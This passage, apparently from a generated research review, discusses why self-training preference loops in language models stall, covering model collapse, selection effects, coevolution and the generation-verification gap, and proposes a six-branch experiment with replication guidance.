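The third explanation is model collapse, in which models lose information when they train on generated data. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues distinguished an early stage, in which errors accumulate and the model drifts from the original data, from a late stage, in which rare outcomes disappear permanently.

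Sampling alone can eliminate a good answer, even if the judge makes no mistakes and the opponent stays the same. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 61% chance of being absent from 5,000 samples. If it is absent and the next model copies those samples exactly, the answer is lost.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a loop that uses only generated data ends with a single outcome. Loops that mix in human data are safe if the generated share stays below a limit that depends on the task. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites evidence that keeping the human data and adding generated data to it over time also reduces collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. These results are compatible because a model can stop improving without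 its outputs collapsing.

Preference loops differ from this basic case because they select their data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of generated data worked better than unfiltered data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected answers, which simple retraining doesn't do.

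#### Collapse through selection

Selection can cause model collapse by itself. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a model generates several candidates, a Bradley-Terry rule picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. With two candidates, exact retraining multiplies each answer's probability by twice its win rate against the current model. This is close to the ideal SPPO update, so for selected data, model collapse and coevolutionary selection are partly the same process.

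With one fixed reward, the model ends up giving only the highest-reward answers. Falahati and colleagues show that switching at random between two rewards can prevent this without human data. Suppose the loop uses each reward half the time, and each reward boosts the other's top-scoring answers at most a tenth as much as its own. Under the theorem's other conditions, each group of top-scoring answers eventually keeps between 44% and 56% of the probability. Averaging the two rewards would not have this effect, because the average is itself one fixed reward.

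In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), people's preferences change too, shifting towards whatever the model produces. This loop meets Cartlidge's definition of coevolution. Without human reference data, an answer with a large enough head start takes over, and people come to prefer it. With enough reference data, the loop has one stable outcome wherever it starts.

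Stability may require a great deal of human data. In the analysis, the bound on how strongly one round of selection responds to a change in the model is never below 6. A proof that relies on this bound works only if selected data makes up less than a sixth of the training set, or less than 1% when people choose more decisively. Because the bound is a worst case, real loops may well be stable with less human data.

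### Where the explanations disagree

The generation-verification gap is only partly a rival explanation, because it is also a measurement. Disengagement would produce a gap of zero too, since filtering changes nothing when all answers tie. The two explanations differ on what would restore the gap. If the judge's ability is the limit, the loop needs a better judge, but if the comparisons have become uninformative, the same judge should work again with better opponents or problems.

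Comparing current answers with stored older ones is a good test of the two explanations only if the older answers separate the current ones. Suppose the judge rates two current answers as equal, but one beats a stored answer and the other loses to it. Coevolution then predicts that using the stored answer as an opponent will restart learning. The gap explanation predicts this only if the extra comparison makes the judge's choices more accurate.

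If the problem is sharpening, old opponents shouldn't raise the limit, because they contain no solutions beyond the starting model's reach. They also shouldn't fix model collapse if they serve only as opponents and the policy never trains to reproduce them. Temporal Self-Rewarding improved by using old answers as rejected examples, but its success doesn't settle the matter, because it chose those answers for their low scores and not for how well they separated the current answers.

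### An experiment to separate them

A useful experiment would start from one stalled loop and change one thing at a time. An open model with about 8 billion parameters could train on mathematics problems, using its own pairwise verdicts. The researchers would use the answer key only for measurement. Once two rounds in a row brought no more improvement than a frozen model appears to show, they would copy the checkpoint into six branches and train each for three more rounds, with the same number of updates and training examples.

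One branch would continue unchanged. The table gives the expected results of the other five if a given explanation were the main reason for the stall.

| Change | Lost comparisons (coevolution) | Weak judge (gap) | Sharpening | Model collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old opponents that separate current answers | Learning restarts | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain |
| Old opponents that every current answer beats | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain |
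| A stronger judge relabels the same answers | Little gain if the answers really are equal | Learning restarts | Pass@1 rises, within the starting model's reach | Variety keeps falling |
| A stronger model's solutions to rarely solved problems | Little gain on other problems | The policy learns the solutions, but self-judging stays stalled | Reach grows beyond the starting model's | Some variety returns |
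| Varied human solutions to problems the starting model often solves | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Variety returns, then learning restarts |

The second branch in the table is a control. If easily beaten opponents helped as much as informative ones, the benefit would come from pushing the policy away from its old answers rather than from better selection. The human solutions also serve as a control, separating model collapse from limited reach, because they add variety without teaching the model to solve problems it could hardly solve before.

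Before the branches split, the researchers should measure the generation-verification gap directly. If it is still large, the judge can find better answers but the model isn't learning from them, and none of the four explanations accounts for the stall. The researchers should also mark the prompts on which stored answers distinguish between current ones, because coevolution predicts that the first branch will improve mainly there.

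The main measures would be pass@1, pass@128, the share of prompts with usable pairs, the accuracy of those pairs, and the number of different solution methods. Pair accuracy is especially important in the first branch. If it rises with the policy's performance, a defender of the gap explanation could argue that old opponents helped by improving the judge. If learning restarts because more prompts yield usable pairs, while pair accuracy stays the same, lost comparisons are the better explanation.

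*Phantom Gains* shows that such an experiment needs a lot of replication. When Xu and colleagues evaluated an untrained model twice with 128 attempts per problem, it appeared to have learned 7 of the 25 problems it had missed the first time. Requiring two successes removed all seven. But across 110 comparisons between frozen evaluations, about 6% of missed problems still passed this stricter test. The researchers therefore recommend pooling many evaluations of the untrained model and testing each problem against that baseline.

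They also found that the ratio of lost to gained problems ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across training seeds for a single method. Each branch should run from at least three seeds, preferably five, with over 1,000 test problems. Researchers should record how often answers hit the length limit, because in *Phantom Gains* a fixed limit made the most effective method look the most destructive.
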